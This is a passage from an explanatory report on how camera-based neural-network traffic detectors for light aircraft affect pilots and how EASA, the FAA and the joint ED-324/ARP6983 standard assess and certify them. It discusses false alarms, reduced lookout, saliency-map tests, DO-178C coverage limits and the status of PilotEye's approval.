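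The software can also send the wrong part of the image, so the crop shows empty sky. Cima and colleagues classify this failure as minor because the picture is optional and the crew can decide without it. That seems too lenient, because a pilot who has learned to treat the crop as proof may conclude from an empty one that the alarm is false and dismiss a real aircraft.

A cropped image cannot confirm that the sky is empty. Cima and colleagues accept that reporting no aircraft is harder to justify than reporting a detection, although missing an aircraft may be the more serious failure. They suggest showing where the network's confidence came closest to the reporting threshold, or finding known images that produce similar activity in the network and checking that those contain no aircraft. Both methods depend on the network's own response, so if it barely responds to a glider, its scores will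 be similar to those for empty sky.

An empty display rules out fewer hazards than a pilot might assume. PilotEye's 60-degree forward view covers a sixth of the horizon. According to AOPA, the system tolerates some dirt, fog and precipitation on the lens, but its performance declines as visibility worsens. Unless a monitor triggers a warning, an empty display looks the same in haze as in clear air.

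### What alerts do to a pilot's attention

*Cockpit Displays of Traffic Information and Pilot Bias in Time-to-Contact Judgments* describes a simulator experiment that used a conventional traffic display, not a neural network. Fourteen general aviation pilots had to identify the aircraft that posed the highest risk. People tend to judge urgency by distance, but a more distant aircraft can arrive sooner if it is closing faster. An aircraft one nautical mile away that closes at 60 knots will arrive in 60 seconds, while one two miles away that closes at 240 knots will arrive in 30. The researchers tested whether a visual cue would reduce this bias.

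| Cue | Correct choices | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 6.1 s |
| Colour change | 96.0% | 3.7 s |
| Blinking | 96.0% | 3.2 s |

The cues cut wrong choices by two thirds and saved two to three seconds. They also reduced the visual attention the task required, although with the colour change the task still took 57 per cent of the pilots' visual attention. These effects are large, but few pilots were tested and they performed the task on the display. With a camera, the cue would depend on an estimated time to collision, which a half-pixel error can badly distort. A cue on the wrong aircraft could draw the pilot's attention to it just as quickly.

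An alert should also make it easier to find the aircraft outside, because it narrows the search. If the pilot would otherwise search a region 60 degrees wide and 20 high, a symbol that narrows the search to 10 by 10 degrees cuts the area to a twelfth. Search time probably falls by less than that, because the pilot has to look down, read the display, look up and refocus. In a turn of 3 degrees per second, a symbol that is one second old also points 3 degrees away from the aircraft.

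**False alarms** reduce these gains. The developers told Vertical they would have to prove that false alarms do not distract pilots "too much", but did not give a limit. The winner of Amazon's contest raised 0.30 false alarms an hour. If an unannounced aircraft on a collision course appears once in 10,000 hours, as assumed earlier, the pilot would see 3,000 false alarms for each such threat. Someone who flies 100 hours a year would get 30 false alarms a year and encounter one such threat every 100 years. Correct alerts about harmless traffic would help preserve the pilot's confidence.

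False alarms can do harm even when pilots don't ignore alerts, because a sensible response to an unreliable alert is to check the cropped image first. If the check takes three seconds, two aircraft closing at 120 metres per second come 360 metres nearer.

**Reduced lookout** is the corresponding risk with a detector that is usually right. Let *c* be the share of threats the camera detects, *r* the share of alerts the pilot handles successfully, and *s* the share of threats the pilot would find without an alert. If the pilot and the camera miss aircraft independently, the share that neither deals with is

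$$
P=(1-c)(1-s)+c(1-r)
$$

For a careful pilot who finds 90 per cent of threats unaided, a camera that detects 80 per cent would cut the share of unhandled threats from 10 to 6 per cent, assuming the pilot succeeds after 95 per cent of alerts. If the pilot then looked out less and found only 60 per cent of the threats the camera missed, the share would rise to 12 per cent, which is worse than having no camera. A pilot who finds only half of all threats unaided would still be much safer with the camera, even if they found only 20 per cent of the threats it missed.

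These figures are invented, and whether the camera helps careful pilots depends on the real change in *s*. The hazard assessment assumes that *s* does not change, and Cima and colleagues left human factors out of their report. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA gives enhanced visual traffic detection as an example of a system that it does not expect to change how the crew operate. But in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little.

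Developers could measure the effect by tracking pilots' eyes on ordinary flights with and without the display. In simulator sessions, they could also include an occasional aircraft that the display omits. Both kinds of test would need to last long enough for pilots to get used to the display.

### How saliency maps work

Pilots can check a detection against what is actually there, but engineers also need to know why the network made it. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a result. Engineers can make one by covering parts of the image, as in the test proposed for the traffic cones. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 512-by-512 tile without overlap takes 1,024 runs of the network, or about 19 seconds at the earlier example's rate of 18.5 milliseconds per tile.

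A faster method uses the same kind of calculation as training. If *g(x)* is the network's score for "helicopter" on image *x*, small changes to an original image *x₀* alter the score by approximately

$$
g(x)-g(x_0)\approx\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x_{0,i}),\qquad w_i=\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}
$$

The map shows the size of *wᵢ* for each pixel. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the values. A flight computer doesn't need to support the backward pass, so developers would normally make these maps on the ground.

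Covering an area of the image shows the effect of removing it, while the gradient shows the effect of a very small change. Small changes hardly move a score that is close to 1. With the usual S-shaped function for a two-way decision, the gradient contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the confidence. This factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.0025 at 0.9975, so the same pattern of influence would give a map 100 times fainter for the more confident detection, unless the developers rescale it.

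Cima and colleagues cite a classifier that Ribeiro's group trained to tell huskies from wolves. A saliency map showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background. A similar map could show that an aircraft detector responds to a logo.

### Tests of a saliency map

A map can look sensible and still reveal nothing about the network. Cima and colleagues report that Adebayo's group found this with several popular methods, using three kinds of test:

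- They replaced the trained weights with random ones. A useful map should change, because the network no longer knows anything.
- They trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Its maps should differ from the original network's, because the labels no longer match what is in the images.
- They compared the map with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network at all.

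The plain gradient method passed, as did Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer according to their influence on the result. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive influences to give clearer pictures, failed, so clear pictures are a poor reason to choose a method.

Cima and colleagues suggest that developers also require the map to be strongest around the object and weak elsewhere. This requirement can mislead if the test images are too easy. For example, an edge detector would meet it on a photograph of an aircraft in a clear sky. Photographs of aircraft against woodland or rooftops would make a better test.

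Even a map that passes gives only a partial explanation, because it shows which parts of the image influenced the network's answer but not how the network used them. Rudin shows maps for "husky" and "flute" made from the same photograph of a dog. Both highlight much the same areas, so a person who saw only the "flute" map could mistake it for evidence that the photograph shows a flute.

### Engineers, investigators and pilots

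Saliency maps are most useful to engineers because they can compare thousands of images. When a detection is correct, they can check whether the aircraft or its surroundings triggered it. When there is a false alarm, they can look for similar images that cause the same error, which helps separate a systematic fault from an isolated one. As with the traffic cones, each finding is a hypothesis until they test it.

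An accident investigator needs the original data from one event. EASA's guidance calls for recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, stored on board in a memory that can survive a crash. This is demanding for a camera, because an uncompressed 12-megapixel colour frame takes up 36 megabytes, and recording one frame a second adds up to about 130 gigabytes an hour. Compression that discards detail would save space but could alter the few pixels that matter.

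An investigator who had the exact frame and the same fixed weights could run the network again, confirm that it missed the glider and study why the score was low. A recording of the tracks alone would show only that no track existed.

Pilots have little use for a saliency map during an encounter. In its guidance, EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, real-time explanations when time is critical. It relies instead on what the user learned beforehand, which it calls latent explainability. A pilot who knows from training that the detector struggles with white gliders against cloud can look harder in those conditions. EASA consulted on a revised version of the guidance until August 2026.

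### Explanations and trust

Explanations are meant to help people use a system better by showing them what it can and can't do. EASA lists explanations as one influence on trust, alongside experience, predictability and a record of good results. It also notes that an explanation that reports a malfunction will not increase trust. This is appropriate, because explanations should help people match their trust to the system's performance.

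Cima and colleagues warn that explanations can create false confidence, since people tend to notice whatever confirms their beliefs. Adebayo's tests partly support this warning. If a saliency map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, any confidence it inspires is unjustified. But the tests didn't involve pilots, so they don't show how much a misleading explanation would change behaviour in a cockpit.

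Explanations also come mostly with detections, whereas the dangerous errors are misses. A pilot who sees a convincing crop on every flight has good reason to trust the alerts, but may wrongly trust an empty display too. Experience won't correct this mistake because threats are so rare. At one per 10,000 hours, a pilot has only about a 5 per cent chance of meeting any in 500 hours, and so learns almost nothing from hundreds of uneventful hours about how often the camera misses threats.

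In flight, a cropped camera image of the possible hazard is better than a saliency map because the pilot can judge it without understanding the network. Warnings of glare, darkness or a blocked camera are at least as valuable, because the pilot then knows that an empty display is less reliable.

### Whether the pilot has enough time

Code7700, a website for pilots, estimates that even a pilot who knows where to look needs about 12 seconds to sight another aircraft, decide what to do and take evasive action. This rule of thumb allows a rough check. Hughes reports that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles (3.2 kilometres). The table subtracts the 12 seconds, two seconds for the tracker to confirm the aircraft, and the response times from the display experiment.

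| Closing speed | Time to collision at first detection | Left over with a colour cue | Left over with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 knots | 35 s | 17 s | 14 s |
| 240 knots | 26 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| 300 knots | 21 s | 3 s | Under 1 s |

Pilots would read a single symbol faster than the display in the experiment, but they would take longer if they were busy with the radio. The margin is reasonable for slow traffic, but at 300 knots, checking the crop for a few seconds would use it up. Small drones leave no margin. Hughes gives a detection range of a few hundred yards for a 20-pound drone, and an aircraft at 120 knots covers 300 yards in about four seconds.

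Sometimes the pilot can't see the other aircraft even after an accurate alert. On final approach, a low-wing aircraft can descend onto a slower high-wing one while their wings block each pilot's view of the other aircraft. Unlike a TCAS resolution advisory, a traffic-only display doesn't recommend a manoeuvre, so the pilot has to work one out from a symbol. Hughes reports plans to connect PilotEye to an autopilot, which would save time but give the pilot less opportunity to reject a false alarm.

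Keeping the pilot responsible is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, because it settles who must act but doesn't give that person more time or better information. EASA's conference paper also states that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it advises authorities to ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The role is probably realistic for slow traffic detected at full range. But when the camera misses an aircraft, the pilot gets no alert and has only their own lookout, which the display may have weakened.

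## How European and American authorities assess these systems

A pilot's lookout can't make up for every miss, so authorities want evidence about the detector itself before they approve it. For conventional airborne software, much of the evidence comes from following DO-178C, a standard published by the American organisation RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Both EASA and the FAA accept it as a way of complying with their rules.

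### What DO-178C can and can't show

Cima and colleagues' design suppresses traffic output below 300 feet. A programmer writes that requirement as a line of code that compares the height with 300 and takes one of two branches. Testers try 299 feet and 301 feet while a tool records which lines run. If the program also contained leftover code that muted alerts at 5,000 feet, no test based on the requirements would run it, and the record would show that those lines had not run.

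Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, and the requirement becomes stricter as the development assurance level (DAL) rises. At level C, the tests have to execute every statement. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The code that runs a CNN consists mainly of loops that multiply, add and set negative results to zero. Processing a single image tile of empty sky runs all of this code, so one test case can achieve 100 per cent structural coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Coverage would stay at 100 per cent even if every trained weight were replaced with a random number and the network could no longer find an aircraft. Structural coverage can't reveal why Daedalean's network reported traffic cones as helicopters,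 because the cause lies in the weights.

Tracing has the same limit, because no particular weights correspond to "glider". SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts this with conventional design, which people produce in a form that others can read and audit.

DO-178C remains useful for the tracker, the display and the code that runs the network. The trained network can itself serve as a requirement: given these weights and this tile, the program must produce these scores. Testers can check that by ordinary means, but the check doesn't show whether the scores are right for a white glider in front of a cloud.

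### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean developed a W-shaped assurance cycle for neural networks in their first joint study. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other, testing each level against the matching requirements. With a trained network, they also have to check what it learned before they check how the flight computer runs it. This adds a second V, making a W.

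Suppose a traffic detector must find, in each frame, 95 per cent of aircraft within 3 kilometres that have a wingspan of at least 10 metres. The developers first turn this requirement and the operational design domain (ODD) into data requirements. If they distinguish four backgrounds, three heights of the sun and five bands of distance, they must cover 60 combinations, and 50 encounters for each would make 3,000. They also specify how accurate the labels must be and which images to reject. An auditor can compare these requirements with the ODD and with a count of the images collected, and might notice, for example, that the requirements omit snow-covered ground.

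People who did not label the images should then check the labels. If the labellers overlooked a tenth of the aircraft and the network missed the same ones, a measured recall of 95 per cent would mean a true recall of 85.5 per cent. Checkers can find such errors by comparing the labels with the other aircraft's recorded positions. They also confirm that frames from one flight do not appear in both the training and the test images. Paul and colleagues recommend a stricter separation, in which the people who qualify the network and those who develop it never share data.

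Along with the network, training produces records that identify the images, the software version, the settings and every training run, so an engineer can trace the installed network back to its data. After the error with the traffic cones, such records would help engineers find every training image that showed a helicopter's mast. Engineers can also see from them how many versions the developers compared, which affects how far to trust the best one's score. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers have to qualify the training tools only if they claim credit for them, and EASA prefers developers to rely on checks of the finished network.

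Developers test the network on images that played no part in its development. They report recall, false alarms, the effect of small changes to the image, and a generalisation bound. They need to report results for each condition separately. For example, if 10 per cent of the test aircraft are below the horizon, a network that finds 70 per cent of those and 98.9 per cent of the rest has an overall recall of 96 per cent. It would meet a requirement for 96 per cent overall recall but miss three in ten aircraft seen against the ground.

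In the remaining steps, the developers compress and convert the network for the aircraft's own equipment, document each change and show that none of them made it perform worse. They rerun the tests on the flight computer and measure how long it takes to process each frame. If recall fell by 8 percentage points, as it did for the satellite ship detector, it would drop from 96 per cent to 88 and fail the requirement. The developers have to make this comparison on the integrated system, because separate tests of the software and the hardware can't show that the installed network still matches the trained one. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it has to work out which evidence to produce again.

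Finally, the developers test the detector together with the tracker and display and compare the results with the hazard assessment. The process makes omissions easier to find, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance. EASA leaves applicants to choose suitable performance measures, so an applicant can follow every step and still set a weak requirement.

Daedalean helped design the process that EASA would use to judge the company's product. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that EASA drew on both of its joint studies with Daedalean when it drafted its first guidance. This gave the guidance a realistic basis, but other developers' systems may need checks that neither study considered.

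### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

Hughes reports that PilotEye is at Level 1 on EASA's AI scale, which covers systems that assist a person. A detector that steered the aircraft while a pilot supervised would probably be Level 2, and one on an aircraft with no pilot would be Level 3.

These levels are separate from the DAL, which depends on how severe the worst failure would be. A Level 1 detector can still contribute to a serious accident. Under the FAA's table, the unannounced misses that Cima and colleagues classify as hazardous would require DAL B in a commuter aeroplane, but only DAL C in the lightest class.

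That difference matters because EASA will at first accept only machine-learning components below levels A and B, and only those trained offline on labelled examples. It also does not allow a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. Under the FAA's table, the same traffic detector could therefore qualify in a light single-engine aeroplane but not in a commuter aeroplane, unless the developer could justify a lower severity there. This helps explain why developers began with light aircraft.

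EASA has published its expectations in stages. Ryan reports where the two rule proposals stood in September 2026.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2, including learning assurance, explainability and ethics | Published guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September |
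| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general specifications to individual areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

The concept papers are guidance. NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, is the first step towards rules. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which does not. EASA intends to add other methods later.

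EASA's proposed Issue 3 extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It also covers operations where the human is remote or absent. These would include an autonomous traffic detector, so no final guidance or formal rule proposal covers that use yet.

Developers can apply for certification before the rules are in place, because EASA can set special conditions for one product and record the agreed evidence in documents called certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that several companies had already applied this way.

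In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA also advised authorities to ask how an operator will notice declining performance after approval. This is difficult for a traffic detector, because a missed glider usually leaves no record. Comparing the detector's results with the positions that some aircraft broadcast would partly solve the problem. If the detector found 400 of 500 such aircraft within its range one year and 350 of 500 the next, its recall would have fallen from 80 to 70 per cent. The manufacturer could then look for a cause, such as ageing lenses or flights in a new region. The comparison would be less informative about gliders, which are harder to see and often broadcast nothing.

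### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, after two years of technical meetings with industry. The agency plans to keep existing certification methods except where they are clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. The first approvals will cover only learned systems, which suits detectors like Daedalean's.

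When existing methods don't fit a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and deliberately chose a level D function. It submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance, but the network still had to meet the usual standard for that level.

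The project is a useful precedent for the documentation but a limited one for camera-based systems. Collins's network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which the developers can presumably run to obtain the correct altitude for as many inputs as they need. A traffic detector has no such reference, so its developers depend on human labels or recorded positions. Its errors can also be more serious, since a missed glider can cause a collision, while a poor altitude recommendation may waste fuel.

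The FAA has also told industry that it wants applicants to set requirements for certain characteristics of a finished network and to measure them. The last column applies these characteristics to a traffic detector.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible evidence for a traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the answers in the modelling data | How closely boxes match the labels |
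| Behaviour | Output inside and outside the ODD | What the network reports by day, at dusk and in cloud |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Share of aircraft missed in new encounters |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | Margin of error around each detected position |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Whether a slight change in brightness removes a box |
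| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images for every listed background, light and distance |

"Precision" here means closeness to the expected answer, not the share of detections that are real objects. Data completeness is also much harder to show for a camera than for the altitude network. A developer can space test points evenly across a few measurements, such as weight and temperature, but not across the 786,432 values in an image tile, so they have to describe the images by a list of conditions instead.

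Two FAA research reports from 2026 show that much remains unsettled. One of them, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, reviews existing verification methods and runtime assurance, and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The work ended in September 2024, so the report doesn't assess the later European proposals.

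### The overarching properties argument

In the other report, from July 2026, Paul and colleagues set out what an applicant has to show about the finished product, rather than prescribing a process. They use three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit.

- Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
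- Correctness means that the product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the requirements call for has no unacceptable effect.

For a traffic detector, the argument for intent would have to specify whether "traffic" includes parachutes and birds. The argument for correctness would rest largely on test results from before and after the detector is installed on the flight computer. The argument for innocuity would have to cover behaviour that nobody requested, such as detecting traffic cones.

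Paul and colleagues apply the argument to the hypothetical runway alignment system described earlier, with its three cameras and three networks, and assume that it needs level A. They had previously tried the method on a level D system and wanted a case where failure would have more serious consequences. DO-178C and the corresponding hardware standard could still cover the system's conventional parts.

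Innocuity is the hardest property to establish. A reviewer of ordinary software can look for code that no requirement calls for, but this doesn't work for a network because no identifiable part of it detects cones. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then write a requirement to deal with each one, either for the network or for equipment that receives its output. They conclude that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable effect.

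This conclusion holds only if the list is complete, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote is hard to prove. If nobody had thought of cones, the argument would have looked complete even though the fault remained.

A real case would also need more detailed requirements than their examples. One requires the system to calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway but gives no permitted error, so a network that was always 10 degrees wrong would still meet it. Another requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the system ran at the rate of the training images, one per second, an aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second would cover 400 metres before the announcement. With its nose 2 degrees off the centreline, it would drift 14 metres sideways, more than halfway to the edge of a runway 45 metres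 wide.

A faster system would shorten that delay, but the rule would still miss an error that all three networks share, such as the same wrong angle at night.

The example is also simpler than any practical system. Its simulated images all show one runway, each image is reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and the network has only 160 neurons before its two outputs. The report sets out what each part of the argument would have to prove but doesn't supply the evidence. Its open questions include how to give a network a failure probability, how to test whether data represent a complex environment, and how to define an unfamiliar image well enough to filter it out. A notice at the front states that the document is not FAA policy. It is therefore a proposal for organising a level A case, and no authority has accepted a vision system based on it.

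### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "standards-first" and the FAA's "applications-first". EASA wants shared terms and objectives in place before the first approvals, so that applicants know what evidence to collect. This helps developers of camera systems because some evidence is expensive to add later. A developer who learns after 500 hours of flying that the test data needed recorded positions for the other aircraft may have to fly again. EASA's rules must also fit the AI Act.

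The FAA starts with applications because real projects show which existing methods fail and what new evidence is practical. Authorities can learn from low-risk functions before they approve anything more critical. A standard written too early could require a measurement that nobody can make, or fail to address a fault that becomes obvious in the first product.

Each approach has a drawback. EASA has expanded its guidance over several versions, but the binding rules remain unfinished. The FAA gains experience one project at a time, and the developer of a traffic detector can't use an issue paper about cruising altitudes to work out how many gliders to film. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses.

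The approaches overlap. EASA uses special conditions for individual products, and the FAA takes part in writing common standards. According to Daedalean, the FAA's flight tests with the company were also meant to test whether the W-shaped process could meet its aims. The authorities disagree more about what deserves the most weight. The FAA worries that the draft joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network.

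A traffic detector needs both careful records and tests of the finished network. Careful records don't make a weak detector safe, but tests can't replace them, because a practical test programme is too small to reveal every rare failure and its results mean little if test images leaked into training. If the tests show that the detector misses too many aircraft, that result should outweigh the records.

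Differences between the authorities could force a manufacturer to prepare two sets of evidence for one product. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings. Their employers, Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, would all save money if both authorities used a single process.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

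EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, have been working on a common standard since they formed a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The standard treats a trained model and its data processing as one unit, a "machine learning constituent", with its own requirements and tests. In the traffic detector, that unit would probably include the tiling and normalisation of images and the network. Existing standards would still apply to the rest of the system.

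The August 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE describes the seventh draft. It covered non-adaptive supervised learning up to level C. It left out information security and human factors, which the committee assigned to separate groups. These limits exclude much of what earlier sections found important:

- **Higher levels.** Developers could not use the standard for a detector that needs level A or B. This rules out most autonomous uses, in which a missed aircraft can be catastrophic.
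- **Other kinds of learning.** A network that kept learning in flight would fall outside the standard, as would a controller trained by trial and error. So, apparently, would a monitor based on an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images without labels. Daedalean's monitor, which compares several networks trained on labelled runways, would fit better.
- **Information security.** The standard would not settle how to protect the weights from theft or the camera from a deliberate attack.
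- **Human factors.** A detector could meet the standard even if its display led pilots to look out less.

Other rules can cover some of these subjects, and EASA's proposal includes human factors, but complying with ED-324 alone would not show that a traffic detector makes flying safer.

The committee limited the first issue to level C to reduce the harm if the new methods prove inadequate, and to networks with fixed weights so that an authority can test the same network that will fly. Agreement was difficult even within this scope, as the first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

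The committee missed its June 2026 target for publishing ED-324. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports on human factors and information security have the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Even after publication, the FAA and EASA would each have to recognise the standard before applicants could rely on it as they do on DO-178C.

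### What authorities have certified

In October 2025, AOPA reported that no authority had certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. By that account, no in-flight CNN hazard detector had been certified for any use. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics still described safety-critical roles as a step beyond AI's existing work in commercial aviation. Neither Ryan's article nor EASA's conference paper, both from September 2026, mentions a certified detector. An approval since October 2025 remains possible, because none of these later sources is a complete list of certificates.

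PilotEye appears to have come closest to certification. Avidyne, the American avionics manufacturer that developed it with Daedalean, applied to the FAA in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, a company-written article. Warwick later gave early 2025 as the expected date of certification, and AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) put it at the end of that year. By June 2025, the authorities had completed two of the four audits that accompany development. Destinus completed its $225 million purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026).

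A first applicant has to agree on new kinds of evidence with two authorities that are still writing their guidance, so the repeated delays don't show that the detector failed a test. But the forecast dates came mostly from the developer and proved too optimistic, so similar forecasts for more autonomous systems deserve caution.

Daedalean sought approval for systems that would only show traffic to a pilot. It developed both PilotEye and the helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, to level C. AIN reported in May 2025 that Daedalean had applied to EASA to install Ailumina Vista in small rotorcraft. Approval of either product would not cover landing guidance or automatic avoidance. Hughes reports that Daedalean did not expect a Level 3 system for electric vertical take-off aircraft to be ready for certification until 2028.
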